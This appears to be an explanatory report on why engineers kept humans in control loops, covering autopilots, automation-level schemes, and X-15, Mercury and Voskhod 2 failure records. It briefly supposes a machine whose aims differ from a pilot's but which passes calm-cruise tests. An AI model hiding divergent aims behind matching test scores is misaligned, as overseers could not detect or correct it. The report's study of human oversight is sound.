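# Why engineers kept humans in control loops, and whether those reasons survive capable AI

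## What does it mean to keep a human in a control loop?

A control loop repeatedly measures the state of a system, compares it with a goal, and acts to reduce the difference. A thermostat does this, and so does a driver keeping a car in its lane. Keeping a human in the loop means requiring a person to perform or approve each action.

Engineers have had an alternative to continuous human control for more than a century. *Autopilot* (Hirschman, 2022) reports that Lawrence Sperry invented the first aircraft autopilot in 1912 to relieve pilots of the tiring work of holding heading and altitude for hours. Airliner crews today often switch the autopilot on shortly after takeoff and off on the final approach, but the pilots are still aboard. Since the late 1950s, when spacecraft designers had to decide what an astronaut would do in a largely automatic capsule, engineers have given several different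 reasons for keeping a person at the controls. Some concern safety, others money or status, and better machines do not weaken them all equally.

### Holding altitude by hand and by autopilot

A pilot is cruising at 8,000 feet in a light aircraft. The pilot glances at the altimeter, sees 7,960 and eases back on the control column. The nose rises and the aircraft climbs, and as the needle nears 8,000 the pilot lowers the nose again. The pilot is running two loops, one inside the other. The slow outer loop turns an altitude error into a desired pitch, the angle of the nose above or below the horizon. In the fast inner loop, the pilot watches the artificial horizon and moves the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail, until the aircraft has that pitch.

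An autopilot closes the same loops with a stored number, a pressure sensor and a motor. In Garmin's *Altitude Hold Mode (ALT)* (2026), the goal is the aircraft's altitude at the moment the pilot selects the mode, to the nearest 10 feet. A simple rule for the outer loop would be:

climb rate = k × (target altitude − measured altitude)

If k is 5 feet per minute for each foot of error, an aircraft 40 feet low climbs at 200 feet per minute. The climb slows as the gap closes, so the error falls to about 15 feet after 12 seconds and 5 feet after 24. A larger k closes the gap faster, but there is always some delay between measurement and action. If a controller reacts both late and forcefully, it overshoots, corrects the overshoot, and can swing the aircraft further each time. *Stability Augmentation Mode*, a US Navy training text, describes a smaller loop within the elevator system. An error signal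 drives the actuator, and a sensor on the moving surface sends back an opposing signal that grows with the movement until the two signals cancel.

A control loop holds the measurement steady. An altimeter infers height from air pressure, relative to a setting that the pilot dials in. If the pilot changes that setting while altitude hold is on, the reading changes but the aircraft's height does not. The autopilot then flies the aircraft back to the original altitude reading, according to *TM 1-1510-218-10*, a US Army aircraft manual. A faulty sensor would make the autopilot change the aircraft's height in the same way.

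A control loop also covers only the quantities it was designed to control. Robinson Helicopter (2023) warns pilots that its autopilot holds altitude only by adjusting pitch and does not control engine power, which the pilot must manage. A pilot can therefore be out of the loop for altitude while still in the loop for power, so whether there is a human in the loop can be answered only for a specified loop.

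### The roles a person can have

A pilot flying by hand is the operator. With the autopilot on, the same pilot may be only a backup, a person or device that takes over when the primary controller fails. In another design, the computer might propose each change, such as a descent to 6,000 feet, and wait for the pilot to press a button. The pilot is then an approver of single actions and is still in the loop, because the computer can't make a change until the pilot approves it.

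A supervisor sets the goals, watches the machine pursue them and steps in if something looks wrong. Engineers say this person is "on the loop". The supervisor needs to know what the machine is doing and needs a manual override, a control that lets a person replace or block an automatic action. One Army aircraft alerts its crew when it strays 300 feet or more from the selected altitude, according to *TM 1-1510-225-10*. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, says in its handbook on advanced avionics that pilots must be certain which mode the autopilot is in and check it as part of their regular scan.

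Designers and certifiers work outside the loop. The designer picks k and decides when the autopilot will disconnect itself, and the certifier decides whether the resulting system may carry passengers. An incident that US investigators took up in 1991 involved nearly all of these people. A transport aircraft was cruising at about 31,000 feet when the crew noticed failure lights for the navigation system, checked their instruments and found the aircraft in a steep bank. It lost nearly 10,000 feet before they recovered, and nobody was hurt. The pilots had been supervising and suddenly had to act as the backup. The FAA later cited the incident as a reason to reexamine how it certified autopilots.

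Outside engineering, people have come to use the phrase "human in the loop" loosely. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, criticise a typical definition, which requires only that people have input into an AI system "at some level", as too vague to mean anything in practice. They distinguish a control loop, in which information comes in and instructions go back out, from the everyday sense of being kept in the loop, which is only being told. They would drop the metaphor for systems such as those that sort patients or loan applications, because the decision does not normally flow back to where the information came from. That complaint is fair for such systems, so this report uses a wider term, human oversight, for any arrangement in which a person can check, stop or correct an automated system, from approving single actions to reviewing its overall record.

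### The Fitts list

Because a person can fill many roles in a control loop, someone has to decide which work to give the person and which to give the machine. Paul Fitts, a psychologist at Ohio State University, and nine colleagues made the best-known early attempt in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), a report for a US government board that was planning new equipment. They sketched four possible systems, ranging from full automation to human controllers with better displays, and compared people with the machines of the day to help choose among them.

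| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast, with strong, smooth and precise force |
| Recognizing patterns of light or sound | Repetitive routine work |
| Improvising and changing procedure | Holding information briefly, then wiping it |
| Long-term storage and recall of what is relevant | Deduction, including calculation |
| Induction, from many cases to a general rule | Doing many things at once |
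| Judgment | |

Engineers have usually read the list as a rule for giving each task to the human or the machine, whichever does it better. Some entries were based on measurements. Experimenters had blindfolded and disoriented pilots in the air, then let them see the instrument panel, and the pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin a correction. Fitts and colleagues admitted that other entries were closer to informed opinion. Their case for human flexibility under overload relied on automatic telephone exchanges that had broken down completely in disasters. People who knew the business thought switchboard operators would have got at least some calls through.

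They thought people were poor monitors and that, as a rule, machines should monitor people, so they did not conclude that a person should sit and watch an automatic system. Bainbridge (1983) later sharpened this worry by pointing out the irony that automation can make the human backup's job harder.

A list of the relative strengths of humans and machines becomes dated as machines improve. Fitts and colleagues wrote of "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what machines might later do. *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List* (De Winter and Hancock, 2015) reports a survey that put the list's eleven statements to 249 engineering students and 2,948 people online. Both groups now considered machines better at detection, perception and long-term memory. The survey measured opinion rather than machine performance, but it shows how far people's assumptions had moved from the list.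 The list's statement about induction has since become dated too. In 1951 nobody had built a machine that reasoned inductively, whereas today's learning systems get their abilities by generalizing from many examples.

Parts of the list still work where the relative strengths of people and machines haven't changed. *Fitts' List Revisited* (2025) reports an experiment in which people and robots moved something together. The best arrangement had the human control position and the robot supply force. Participants preferred it to the reverse, and found it more useful and satisfying than doing both jobs themselves.

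The list gives no guidance when the person and the machine are equally good at a task. It also treats the person's abilities as fixed, whatever the machine takes over, and this second gap matters more for human oversight. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, pointed out that automation changes what people do instead of simply replacing them. The 1951 report gives the example of a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot and may lose some skill at flying by hand.

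### Levels of automation

The other classic scheme classifies systems by how much the machine does, regardless of whether the person or the machine is better at it. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied underwater vehicles and robot arms that people control from a distance. Describing the person as simply in or out of the loop is too crude for such an arm. To remove a nut, an operator could teach the arm a short program: grip, turn, pull gently, and if the resistance is still high, turn again. The computer then ran the inner loop by itself, while the person chose which nut to remove and could take control at any time.

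Sheridan and Verplank arranged the possibilities on a ten-level scale. At level one, the person decides without the computer's help. Over the next few levels, the computer goes from listing options to recommending one. At level five, it selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level six, it notifies the person first and proceeds unless the person stops it. From level seven, it acts without prior notice, and the remaining levels differ mainly in how much the person is told afterwards. At level ten, the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone. The line between in the loop and on the loop falls between levels five and six, because from level six the computer acts even if the person doesn't respond.

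A single level for a whole system hides differences between its functions. Parasuraman and colleagues split the work into gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and give each its own level. Altitude hold is then almost fully automatic in moving the elevator but not at all automatic in choosing the target of 8,000 feet. The computer scientist Shneiderman (2020) objects to using a single scale because it implies that more automation must mean less human control. He treats the two as separate dimensions and wants designers to aim high on both. The levels reflect only who has the formal power to act, so a system is at level five whether the pilot checks every proposal or presses "approve" without looking. The scale also doesn't explain why a designer should prefer one level to another.

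### Four arguments and two tests

Designers of aircraft and spacecraft have relied on four arguments for keeping a human in the control loop. The cost argument is that a person is cheaper or lighter than the machinery that would do the same work. The adaptability argument is that people handle unforeseen failures better than automatic systems do. The accountability argument is that someone has to answer for what happens, and in some settings the law requires it. The prestige argument is that pilots and the institutions behind them would lose standing if the pilots became passengers. The adaptability and cost arguments were already present in 1951, when Fitts and colleagues valued flexibility as insurance against complete breakdown and expected that any fixed budget would have one best mixture of people and machines.

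Two questions help to sort these arguments. Does the argument predict more accidents if the person is removed? And would it stop applying if the machine judged as well as the person? These are separate questions, because a person can make a system safer in ways other than judging better than the machine.

An invented case shows how they differ. A cargo airline makes 10,000 flights a year with an autopilot that always chooses what a competent pilot would choose. On two of those flights, an electrical fault stops the motor that moves the elevator. The pilot's control column moves the elevator through a steel cable, so the pilot lands the aircraft by hand. Without pilots, the airline would lose two aircraft a year. This argument for pilots predicts more accidents without them, but the autopilot's equal judgment does not weaken it, because the autopilot had no way to move the elevator. A second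 motor on a separate battery would weaken the argument a great deal. The airline needs redundancy, meaning spare equipment or emergency provisions that can do the work of a failed part, and a pilot with a cable is one way to provide it.

Conversely, suppose the same airline kept pilots only because they picked altitudes that burned less fuel. Removing them would cost the airline money but kill no one, and the airline would have no reason to keep them if a machine picked altitudes equally well.

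### What parity means

The second test needs a standard for "equally well". A machine reaches parity when its decisions are on average as good as a competent human's over the cases tested. But a machine could reach parity in cruise without anyone having tried it on landings, and an average can hide large differences in individual cases.

Suppose a pilot and a machine face the same 1,000 decisions and each gets 10 wrong. Both are 99 percent accurate, whether or not their errors overlap. If they get the same 10 wrong, neither would catch any of the other's mistakes, but if their errors don't overlap at all, every mistake by one shows up as a disagreement with the other.

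Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 decisions are emergencies. The pilot and the machine each make 10 mistakes. The pilot makes 8 in routine flying and 2 in emergencies, while the machine makes all 10 in emergencies. Their overall error rates are equal, but the machine fails in 50% of emergencies and the pilot in 10%.

Equal scores do not show that a machine and a pilot have the same aims, either. In calm cruise, a machine rewarded for smooth flight will make much the same choices as a careful pilot, so a test made up only of calm cruises would not reveal the difference. The difference would appear when another aircraft crossed the path and the only safe response was a violent pull on the controls.

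## Did pilots save flights that automatic systems would have lost?

Soviet cosmonauts made the adaptability argument in the 1960s, when they wanted more manual control of the Soyuz spacecraft. According to Gerovitch's *Human-Machine Issues in the Soviet Space Program*, they said a human operator would make missions more reliable by acting in unexpected situations, coping with broken equipment and making repairs in flight. The spacecraft's designers accepted the cosmonaut as a backup but wanted automatic control as the normal mode. The cosmonauts thought the early flights had shown that people could work in orbit, while the designers mostly thought the same flights had shown that automatic systems were reliable.

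Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. A new vehicle will fail in ways its designers did not foresee.
2. An automatic system corrects only the kinds of failure its designers prepared it for.
3. A trained person can recognize some of the other failures and work out what to do.
4. The person has enough time, information and working equipment to do it.
5. People prevent more losses than they cause.

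If all five are true, removing the person will lead to more accidents. But a pilot can't help if nothing on board still works, and pilots who crash more aircraft than they save are worse than having no pilot. Flight records are needed to tell whether pilots saved more aircraft than they crashed. The most detailed early records come from the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft that a B-52 bomber carried up and released.

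### Replaying the X-15's failures

Robert Nagel, an engineer at the US Air Force Flight Test Center, reviewed every X-15 flight up to November 1, 1961, and worked out what would have happened without the pilot. His results appear in NASA's *Research-Airplane-Committee Report on Conference on the Progress of the X-15 Project* (1961). By then the X-15 had gone up 76 times: 44 free flights, 30 flights that crews called off before release, and two on which it stayed attached to its carrier bomber as planned.

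Nagel listed every problem, however minor, using status reports, pilots' reports and engineers' notebooks. For each one, he recorded what the pilot and any redundancy had done about it. He defined redundancy broadly to include duplicate systems, emergency provisions and fail-safe devices such as relief valves. He then estimated how the flights would have gone for three imaginary X-15s: one with a pilot but no redundancy, one with redundancy but no pilot, and one with neither. For the pilotless versions, he assumed a fairly simple autopilot of the day that never broke down. He gave the pilot no credit for a problem that something else would definitely have caught, and he gave less weight to cases that needed a lot of guesswork.

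| Vehicle | Successful missions out of 44 | Aircraft lost after release |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot and redundancy (the real X-15) | 43 | 0 |
| Pilot only | 24 | 14 |
| Redundancy only | 20 | 18 |
| Neither | 19 | 19 |

An X-15 with neither a pilot nor redundancy would have completed 19 missions, all of them flights on which nothing went wrong. A pilot alone would have added 5 missions, and redundancy alone would have added 1. If these benefits were additive, an X-15 with both would have completed 6 more missions than one with neither. The real X-15 had both and completed 24 more, so 18 of those 24 missions depended on combining a pilot with redundancy.

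Without a pilot or redundancy, 19 aircraft would have been lost. The pilot alone would have saved 5 of them, and redundancy alone would have saved 1. The other 13 were saved because they had both.

The number of aircraft the pilot saved therefore depends on whether the aircraft had redundancy. Removing the pilot from the real X-15 would have led to the loss of 18 aircraft, but adding a pilot to an X-15 without redundancy would have saved only 5. That aircraft would still have crashed 14 times, each time with a pilot on board. Comparing only the number of aircraft lost leaves out this danger to the pilot.

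The mission column includes trouble before release, while the loss column covers only what happened afterwards. With neither a pilot nor redundancy, 12 of the 44 flights would not have reached release, and 6 of those would have gone on to crash. Allowing for this, Nagel put the net loss at 13 aircraft, still almost a third of the flights.

### Why pilots needed spare equipment

The arithmetic of backups explains most of the 18 missions that neither a pilot nor redundancy could have saved alone. Wolman and Okano (1962), in *A Reliability Model and Analysis for Project Mercury*, gave a simple example. An automatic unit, A, does a job. If A fails, the astronaut performs an override, C, which brings in a backup unit, B. If the three succeed or fail independently, then over a single period:

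P(job done) = P(A) + (1 − P(A)) × P(B) × P(C)

Suppose system A works 90 percent of the time, its backup B works 95 percent of the time, and the astronaut gets the override right 90 percent of the time. Together they get the job done 98.55 percent of the time. Removing either the astronaut or the backup lowers that to 90 percent, so neither helps without the other. The X-15 figures are less extreme because a pilot could sometimes cope without spare equipment, and a relief valve can open without anyone's help.

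Robert Hoey, who had worked on planning X-15 missions, later explained in *X-15 Contributions to the X-30* why spare equipment did so little by itself. A device has to detect a fault and switch to the spare, and its designer has to assume in advance what kind of fault it will be. Hoey gives the example of a nose wheel that comes down by accident at four and a half times the speed of sound. Few designers would have prepared an automatic response to that. A pilot can respond to a fault that no designer anticipated, but only if an alternative is available.

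Several failures could also occur on the same flight. The 25 X-15 flights on which something went wrong had 47 incidents that required a pilot, redundancy or both. Nagel pointed out that designers could seldom allow for more than one failure at a time, so the pilot had to deal with the combinations.

### A missile with an imaginary pilot

Boeing ran the same exercise in reverse on the first 60 flights of its Bomarc, an unmanned interceptor missile with little redundancy. Its analysts imagined a Bomarc with a pilot and as much redundancy as the X-15. The figures are the share of missions that succeeded:

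| | With pilot and redundancy | With neither |
|---|---|---|
| X-15 | 98% (real) | 43% (imagined) |
| Bomarc | 97% (imagined) | 43% (real) |

Nagel's estimate for an X-15 without a pilot is close to the Bomarc's actual figure, and his estimate for a Bomarc with a pilot is close to the X-15's. Nagel thought this justified using the method on other experimental vehicles. The Bomarc's record does make his estimate for the pilotless X-15 more believable, because it shows that an unmanned vehicle of that period could fail on more than half of its missions.

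The match is weaker evidence than it looks. According to Hoey, the two teams did their analyses separately but worked out the ground rules together. If those rules were too generous to pilots, both studies would be wrong in the same direction. A missile and a research aircraft also do very different things, so agreement to within a percentage point must be partly luck.

### Rescues in orbit

The Mercury program, which put the first Americans into space, gives fewer cases, but more detail on each. A Mercury spacecraft could fly its whole mission automatically, but many of its systems had a manual override so that NASA could find out what a pilot could do in space. *The Pilot's Role During Mercury Systems Failures* (Boynton, 1964) reviewed the two orbital flights without an astronaut and the four with one.

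| Flight | Main failure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No crew, September 1961 | A loose wire and two failed thrusters wasted fuel | Completed its single orbit, but did not have the fuel for three |
| Chimpanzee, November 1961 | A failed thruster wasted fuel | Controllers ended the flight after two of the three planned orbits |
| Glenn, February 1962 | Four thrusters failed | Glenn flew by hand and completed three orbits |
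| Carpenter, May 1962 | A horizon sensor gave false readings | Carpenter fired the rockets by hand and landed 250 nautical miles too far on |
| Schirra, October 1962 | A cooling valve for the spacesuit was partly blocked | Schirra adjusted the valve and completed six orbits |
| Cooper, May 1963 | Short circuits disabled the automatic controls | Cooper returned by hand and landed about 4 miles from the recovery ship |

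Boynton concluded that the crewed flights had succeeded largely because of the pilots' manual control, but some flights support this better than others. Glenn saved part of his mission, because without him controllers would have had to bring the spacecraft down early, as they did with the chimpanzee. He also kept the retrorocket package attached during re-entry to hold his heat shield on, after a signal indicated that the shield might be loose. The signal was false, and the spacecraft would have survived either way. Schirra's problem arose only because a person on board needed cooling. Nagel had left the pilot's life-support equipment out of his X-15 study for this reason.

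Cooper's flight is the clearest case of a pilot saving a flight. On the nineteenth orbit, he saw an indication that re-entry had begun, although the spacecraft was still in orbit. Moisture had short-circuited the automatic control system and switched it into its re-entry mode, so it could no longer point the spacecraft correctly for retrofire, the rocket burn that slows a spacecraft enough to leave orbit. Then the alternating-current power failed, which disabled the re-entry mode and Cooper's attitude indicators. Cooper lined up the spacecraft by hand, fired the rockets and controlled the re-entry. If he hadn't, the spacecraft would have stayed in orbit for two or three days until air drag brought it down, and the life-support supplies would have run out by then.

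Carpenter's flight is harder to judge. The automatic system would fire the retrorockets only if the spacecraft's measured attitude was within set limits, and the faulty sensor put the measurement outside them. A command from the ground had to pass the same check, but Carpenter was able to bypass it. Because the flight plan was crowded, the fault had become clear only shortly before retrofire. While Carpenter hurried to correct the pitch, the nose swung about 27 degrees to one side. This sideways error caused about 70 percent of the overshoot, according to AmericaSpace's *Pretty Good Oscillations* (2022). The rest came from firing three seconds late and from rockets that were 3 percent weaker than normal.

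Boynton estimated that without a pilot the spacecraft would have landed only about 50 nautical miles past its target, if the automatic system had fired the rockets at all. Nobody could say whether it would have, because the sensor's error kept changing. Yet Boynton wrote in the summary that the miss would "undoubtedly" have been much greater without Carpenter. The analysis supports only the weaker claim that Carpenter returned safely but far off target, while the automatic system might have landed the spacecraft closer or left it stuck in orbit. A ground command that could bypass the attitude check would also have got the rockets to fire.

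The crew of the Soviet spacecraft Voskhod 2 had a similar emergency in March 1965, on the flight that included the first spacewalk. According to Gerovitch, an error in a mathematical model caused the automatic system to register the orientation engines as faulty and shut them down. Because the spacecraft was not correctly oriented, the system also blocked the retrorocket. Ground control told the commander, Pavel Beliaev, to orient the spacecraft by hand.

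Beliaev could not use the optical sight and hand controller from his seat because they were off to one side. Engineers had fitted the new couches at 90 degrees to the original seat and left the controls where they were, according to Drew Ex Machina's *The Mission of Voskhod 2* (2015), though Gerovitch writes that designers had moved the controls. Beliaev took off his helmet and lay across both seats, while his crewmate, Alexei Leonov, crawled under his own seat and held Beliaev by the torso to stop him floating in front of the sight. Before firing the rocket, both had to get back into their seats to balance the spacecraft, which delayed them by 30 or 40 seconds. They overshot, landed in thick forest and spent two nights in the snow before rescuers reached them.

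Cooper, Carpenter and Beliaev all used manual controls that designers had installed in case automatic orientation failed. Nobody had predicted the damp circuits, the drifting sensor or the faulty model, but the backup worked because a person with manual controls can deal with many causes of failure, including ones the designers did not foresee. Most of what the three men did was a prepared backup procedure, although the Voskhod 2 crew improvised the holding and lying across seats.

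### Counting the pilots' mistakes

The official inquiry into Voskhod 2 shows how evidence about pilots and machines can be lost. The investigators noted that the spacecraft's design made it impossible for the crew to fly manually without leaving their seats, and they also criticized the crew for breaking rules. They left both criticisms out of the final report as part of a bargain, so the report can't be used to compare human errors with design errors. Gerovitch learned of the bargain from the private diary of Nikolai Kamanin, the air force general in charge of selecting and training cosmonauts.

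The American studies give much more detail, but they came from organizations with a stake in the answer. Nagel's employer flew the X-15, and Boynton worked at NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center. In the foreword to its 1965 history of the X-15, NASA praised the program for having "kept in proper perspective the role of the pilot". This does not make the figures wrong, and several of Nagel's rules worked against the pilot. But the engineers who judged which flights would have crashed without a pilot already knew how each flight had ended.

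Nagel also counted some harm. Pilots or redundancy contributed to 16 of the 30 flights that crews called off. In 11 of the 16, the contribution came from redundancy and not the pilot, since extra equipment adds parts that can break. Ten of the 16 also had another serious problem, which left a net loss of six missions against a gain of 24. His tables for the 44 free flights list only benefits, but they can't be leaving out many pilot errors that ended missions, because only one of those missions failed.

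Wilson and Gaffney (1964), in *Man's Reliability in the X-15 Aerospace System*, counted the errors of everyone involved. They found that unplanned actions by the pilot had almost doubled the number of flights completed. However, the team that prepared each launch, which included the pilot, made 10 additional launches possible by overcoming malfunctions but caused 13 missions to fail through its errors. Maintenance crews caused another 6 failures in 164 attempts. Overall, Wilson and Gaffney estimated the reliability of the X-15's people at 0.84.

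Not all 13 failures count against pilots, and an unmanned aircraft would also need a ground team. The near-doubling of completed flights is not fully independent evidence, because Wilson and Gaffney cite the full version of Nagel's study.

People can lose a mission when nothing has failed, as in an X-15 flight that James Love and John Palmer describe in the same 1961 NASA volume as Nagel's study. Shortly before release, a pilot in an escorting aircraft reported peroxide flowing from a drain on the X-15's auxiliary power unit. The team shut the unit down, restarted it too soon, got a report of serious vibrations and called off the flight. The escorting pilot had misidentified the drain, and the leak was a small, harmless one of liquid oxygen. Love and Palmer could explain the vibrations only as a patch of rough air.

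### The loss of the third X-15

On November 15, 1967, six years after the period Nagel studied, the third X-15 broke up in flight and killed its pilot, Michael Adams. Its adaptive control system, the MH-96, automatically adjusted how strongly the control surfaces responded as air density changed. It also fired small rockets to steer the aircraft where the air was too thin for the control surfaces to work.

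Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstructed the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after release, a motor in a wingtip experiment began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Managers had not required the experiment to pass environmental tests because they did not consider it critical to flight. Adams reported that the computer and instrument warning lights were on. The data reaching the ground became erratic, and one controller noticed that the altitude and speed it showed no longer matched the radar. The flight controller kept telling Adams that the flight looked good while the aircraft's nose drifted to the right.

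Adams reported a spin just under four minutes after release. The aircraft came out of it after three turns, through some mixture of Adams's technique and the aircraft's natural stability, according to NASA's *X-15 Ship #3 Launched over Delamar Lake, NV*. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move, and the resulting loads tore the aircraft apart.

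This accident is hard to blame on either the pilot or the control system alone. The control system destroyed an aircraft that had already recovered from its spin. But Adams had forgotten to switch that system off when he took manual control, and Barshi and colleagues think switching it off would probably have prevented the oscillations. He had also left the sideways drift uncorrected, probably because he misread an instrument with two display modes. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the aircraft would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had ended the mission at the first clear signs of malfunction.

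Adams also had much less reliable flight information than Cooper. The arcing caused a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent parts fail together. It interfered with both the automatic controls and the pilot's information, and at high altitude Adams had no reliable backup source of flight data. In the formula for backups, P(C), the chance that the human overrides correctly, fell just when A failed, so multiplying the separate reliabilities would have given too high a figure. A single cause had also disabled Cooper's automatic controls and attitude indicators, but he could still judge attitude through his Mercury capsule's window.

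The crash, the program's only fatal accident in 199 flights, does not overturn Nagel's result. Even if Adams were entirely to blame, pilot error would have destroyed one aircraft, while Nagel thought the X-15 program would have lost 18 in its first 44 free flights without pilots. The crash does show that people's ability to adapt is of little use when they don't know their information is false.

### How good was the automatic alternative?

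Nagel's pilotless X-15 is the weakest part of his comparison. He took an aircraft designed around a pilot, replaced the pilot with a 1961 autopilot, and changed nothing else except redundancy. Engineers designing an unmanned X-15 from the start would have added sensors and automatic responses for the failures they considered likely. They would also have changed the design after the first crashes, although Nagel warned that a crash can make the original fault hard to find. His assumption that the autopilot never failed favored the machine, but probably not enough to offset its limited abilities. The 18 lost aircraft measure what pilots added to simple automation, and pilots would have had fewer aircraft to save if the automatic system had been better.

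Before anyone had flown a Mercury mission, NASA had also tried to compare missions with and without an active astronaut. Wolman and Okano estimated the astronaut's reliability by averaging the estimates of five experts, who had some laboratory data and experience from high-performance aircraft to draw on. The published table for the results has no numbers.

Engineers have since improved on the automatic system that broke up the third X-15. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the 1967 failure in a detailed simulation, then used what they learned and decades of later control theory to design a provably correct controller. Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight* reports that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has validated another, much more robust adaptive controller. Engineers developed both after they understood what had gone wrong,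 but the adaptability argument is about failures that nobody has understood yet.

Boynton based part of his conclusion on the technology of 1964, writing that the extra weight and complexity of an automatic replacement for the astronaut would make it impractical "under our present state of technology". Better equipment could make that claim false. In the same closing remarks, he called the pilot's capacity to recognize and act on unpredictable events "irreplaceable". The Mercury flights can't establish that, because none carried an automatic system that could diagnose a fault its designers had not anticipated.

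## Were astronauts given controls for safety or for prestige?

Cooper, Carpenter and Beliaev returned to Earth using manual controls that other people had argued over years earlier. Safety was one reason for installing those controls, and prestige was another, since neither the pilots nor their institutions wanted the crew to be mere passengers. Hardly anyone stated the prestige motive that bluntly at the time, so historians mostly infer it from who wanted which controls and how the crews used them.

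Prestige affected two decisions, the first of which was whether to send people into space at all. The historian David Mindell reports in *Human and Machine in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) that NASA's administrator, James Webb, and the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, argued that a man in space "captures the imagination of the world" in a way that machines alone do not. President Kennedy then set the goal of landing a man on the Moon, which an empty spacecraft could not meet.

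The other decision was how much the people on board would steer. Yuri Gagarin, the first person in space, became a world hero on a flight where he watched instruments, took notes and reported by radio. A country could gain prestige by sending a passenger who didn't fly the craft, so prestige can't explain why anyone gave astronauts dozens of switches.

### Two automatic capsules

The American Mercury and Soviet Vostok spacecraft, which carried the first people into space, could both complete a flight without anyone on board touching a control, and both flew without people first. Their cockpits differed more in switches than in indicators. Gerovitch counts 56 switches and 76 indicators on Mercury's panel, against 4 switches and 35 indicators on Vostok's.

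Switch counts are a crude measure, since a fan switch counts as much as one that fires a rocket, but astronauts also had more emergency functions than cosmonauts. A cosmonaut could point the spacecraft in the right direction and fire the retrorocket. An astronaut could do both, and could also separate the capsule from its booster, trigger the escape system, release the parachute, and drop a failed main parachute to open the second one.

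Mercury's engineers added some of the astronaut's controls as the project went on, according to *Machine-Rating the Men*, a chapter of NASA's official history of the project (Swenson, Grimwood and Alexander, 1966). During 1959, they developed two semi-automatic ways of steering, in addition to the fully automatic and fully manual ones, and added handles and pull rings that duplicated almost every automatic step of the flight. By the middle of 1960, the engineers had lost much of their faith in the automatic equipment because of trouble with it. They began to think it might be simpler to train people to near perfection than to build machinery that never failed.

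That is a safety argument, and later failures of Mercury's automatic controls in orbit supported it. NASA's planners wanted to give the astronaut authority as well as manual controls. *Management Learns Its Limits*, from the same chapter, quotes a January 1960 training proposal under which every command from the ground had to go through the pilot, or have the pilot's agreement, while the pilot was conscious.

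### Test pilots and rocket engineers at NASA

American engineers' views on giving astronauts an active role depended a good deal on where they had worked before. *Man-Rating the Machines*, the preceding chapter of the Mercury history, describes long arguments within the Space Task Group, the NASA team that ran the project. Most of its engineers came from aeronautics and usually voted to give the astronaut as much to do as possible. The Army's rocket engineers in Huntsville, Alabama, who were adapting the Redstone missile to carry the capsule, thought of the astronaut as a passenger throughout 1959.

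Joachim Kuettner, a former test pilot who led the Huntsville work, later explained how aviation differed from missile engineering. In aviation, he said, the pilot's own decisions probably contributed most to the pilot's safety. A missile's warhead was useful only on the target, so missile engineers had developed automatic controls and had never needed to save the payload.

Both groups argued from safety, but for the launch the rocket engineers had the better case, because an exploding booster leaves a person little time to react. Fred Brandner at Huntsville proposed an automatic escape system that would monitor the rocket's attitude and turning rate, its electrical supply, and its engine pressure. If any of these went outside set limits, the capsule would separate from the booster and come down by parachute.

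Test pilots had a professional stake in keeping manual control, as well as a technical preference for it. They founded a professional society in 1955, and its members spent the rest of the decade discussing what a pilot should do in an automated aircraft. Mindell reports that one contributor to its 1960 proceedings complained of the effort "to design man out of the cockpit". Other pilots taunted the early astronaut candidates with the phrase "spam in a can", according to Spitzmiller's *Book Review* of Mindell's later history, *Digital Apollo*. By contrast, John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Telephone Laboratories, thought that all NASA needed to "louse things up completely" was a skilled pilot eager to take the controls.

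The public admired the astronauts whatever controls they had. *Seven Astronauts-In-Training* reports that the seven Mercury astronauts sold their personal stories to Time-Life for $500,000 in August 1959, well before any of them had flown. Extra controls could add little to their fame, but could do more for their standing among other pilots, who were making the jokes.

NASA originally planned to invite astronaut applications from several occupations, but President Eisenhower told it to choose military test pilots, according to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a NASA history of the lunar missions. That simplified selection and avoided the need for security checks. The decision had little to do with flying skill, but it brought in people who wanted to fly and gave them a say in the design. The astronauts' work with the engineers had some direct effect on the capsule's cockpit, hatch and window.

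The pilots did not get all the control they wanted. Neil Armstrong, then an X-15 pilot, worked with colleagues on simulations in which a person steered a multistage rocket by hand from liftoff under high acceleration. They argued that a pilot who was only a passenger was expensive cargo, while one in the control loop might make the launch more reliable. NASA still kept the launch automatic, and Mindell accepts that it had a good technical argument. Computers also flew Apollo to the Moon, into lunar orbit and back through the Earth's atmosphere. The crews shared control of docking and the lunar landing with a computer.

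Astronauts did not fly the launch, the most public part of any mission, which suggests that prestige alone did not decide which controls they were given. They had more success in getting prestigious job titles. NASA first called the three Apollo crew members the pilot, the co-pilot and the systems engineer. It later changed these titles to commander, command module pilot and lunar module pilot, although the lunar module pilot would fly the lander only as a backup.

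### Three explanations for Vostok's automation

People who worked in the Soviet program usually attribute Vostok's automation to the weight its rocket could lift, the background of its engineers, or medical worries. Gerovitch doubts all three.

Spacecraft designers favor the explanation that the Soviets relied on automation because their more powerful rocket could carry the extra weight of duplicate automatic equipment. Gerovitch replies that this explains why the Americans needed an astronaut's help, but not why the Soviets preferred automation, since they could have used the extra weight for better manual controls. The designers assumed that machines were more reliable than people, yet they admitted installing duplicates because a single unit was so unreliable.

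Cosmonauts tend to blame the heavy automation of Soviet spacecraft on the engineers' background. Ponomareva, who trained as a cosmonaut but never flew, writes in *The Human Factor in Space Exploration* (1998) that American spacecraft grew out of aviation, with its respect for the pilot, while Soviet ones grew out of artillery and rocketry, whose engineers had never dealt with a person on board. But Gerovitch points out that Sergei Korolev, the chief designer, began by designing and testing gliders, and that two of his leading deputies had been prominent aircraft designers. When the bureau debated lunar exploration in 1963, one of those aircraft designers wanted automatic spacecraft, and a rocket engineer argued for crews.

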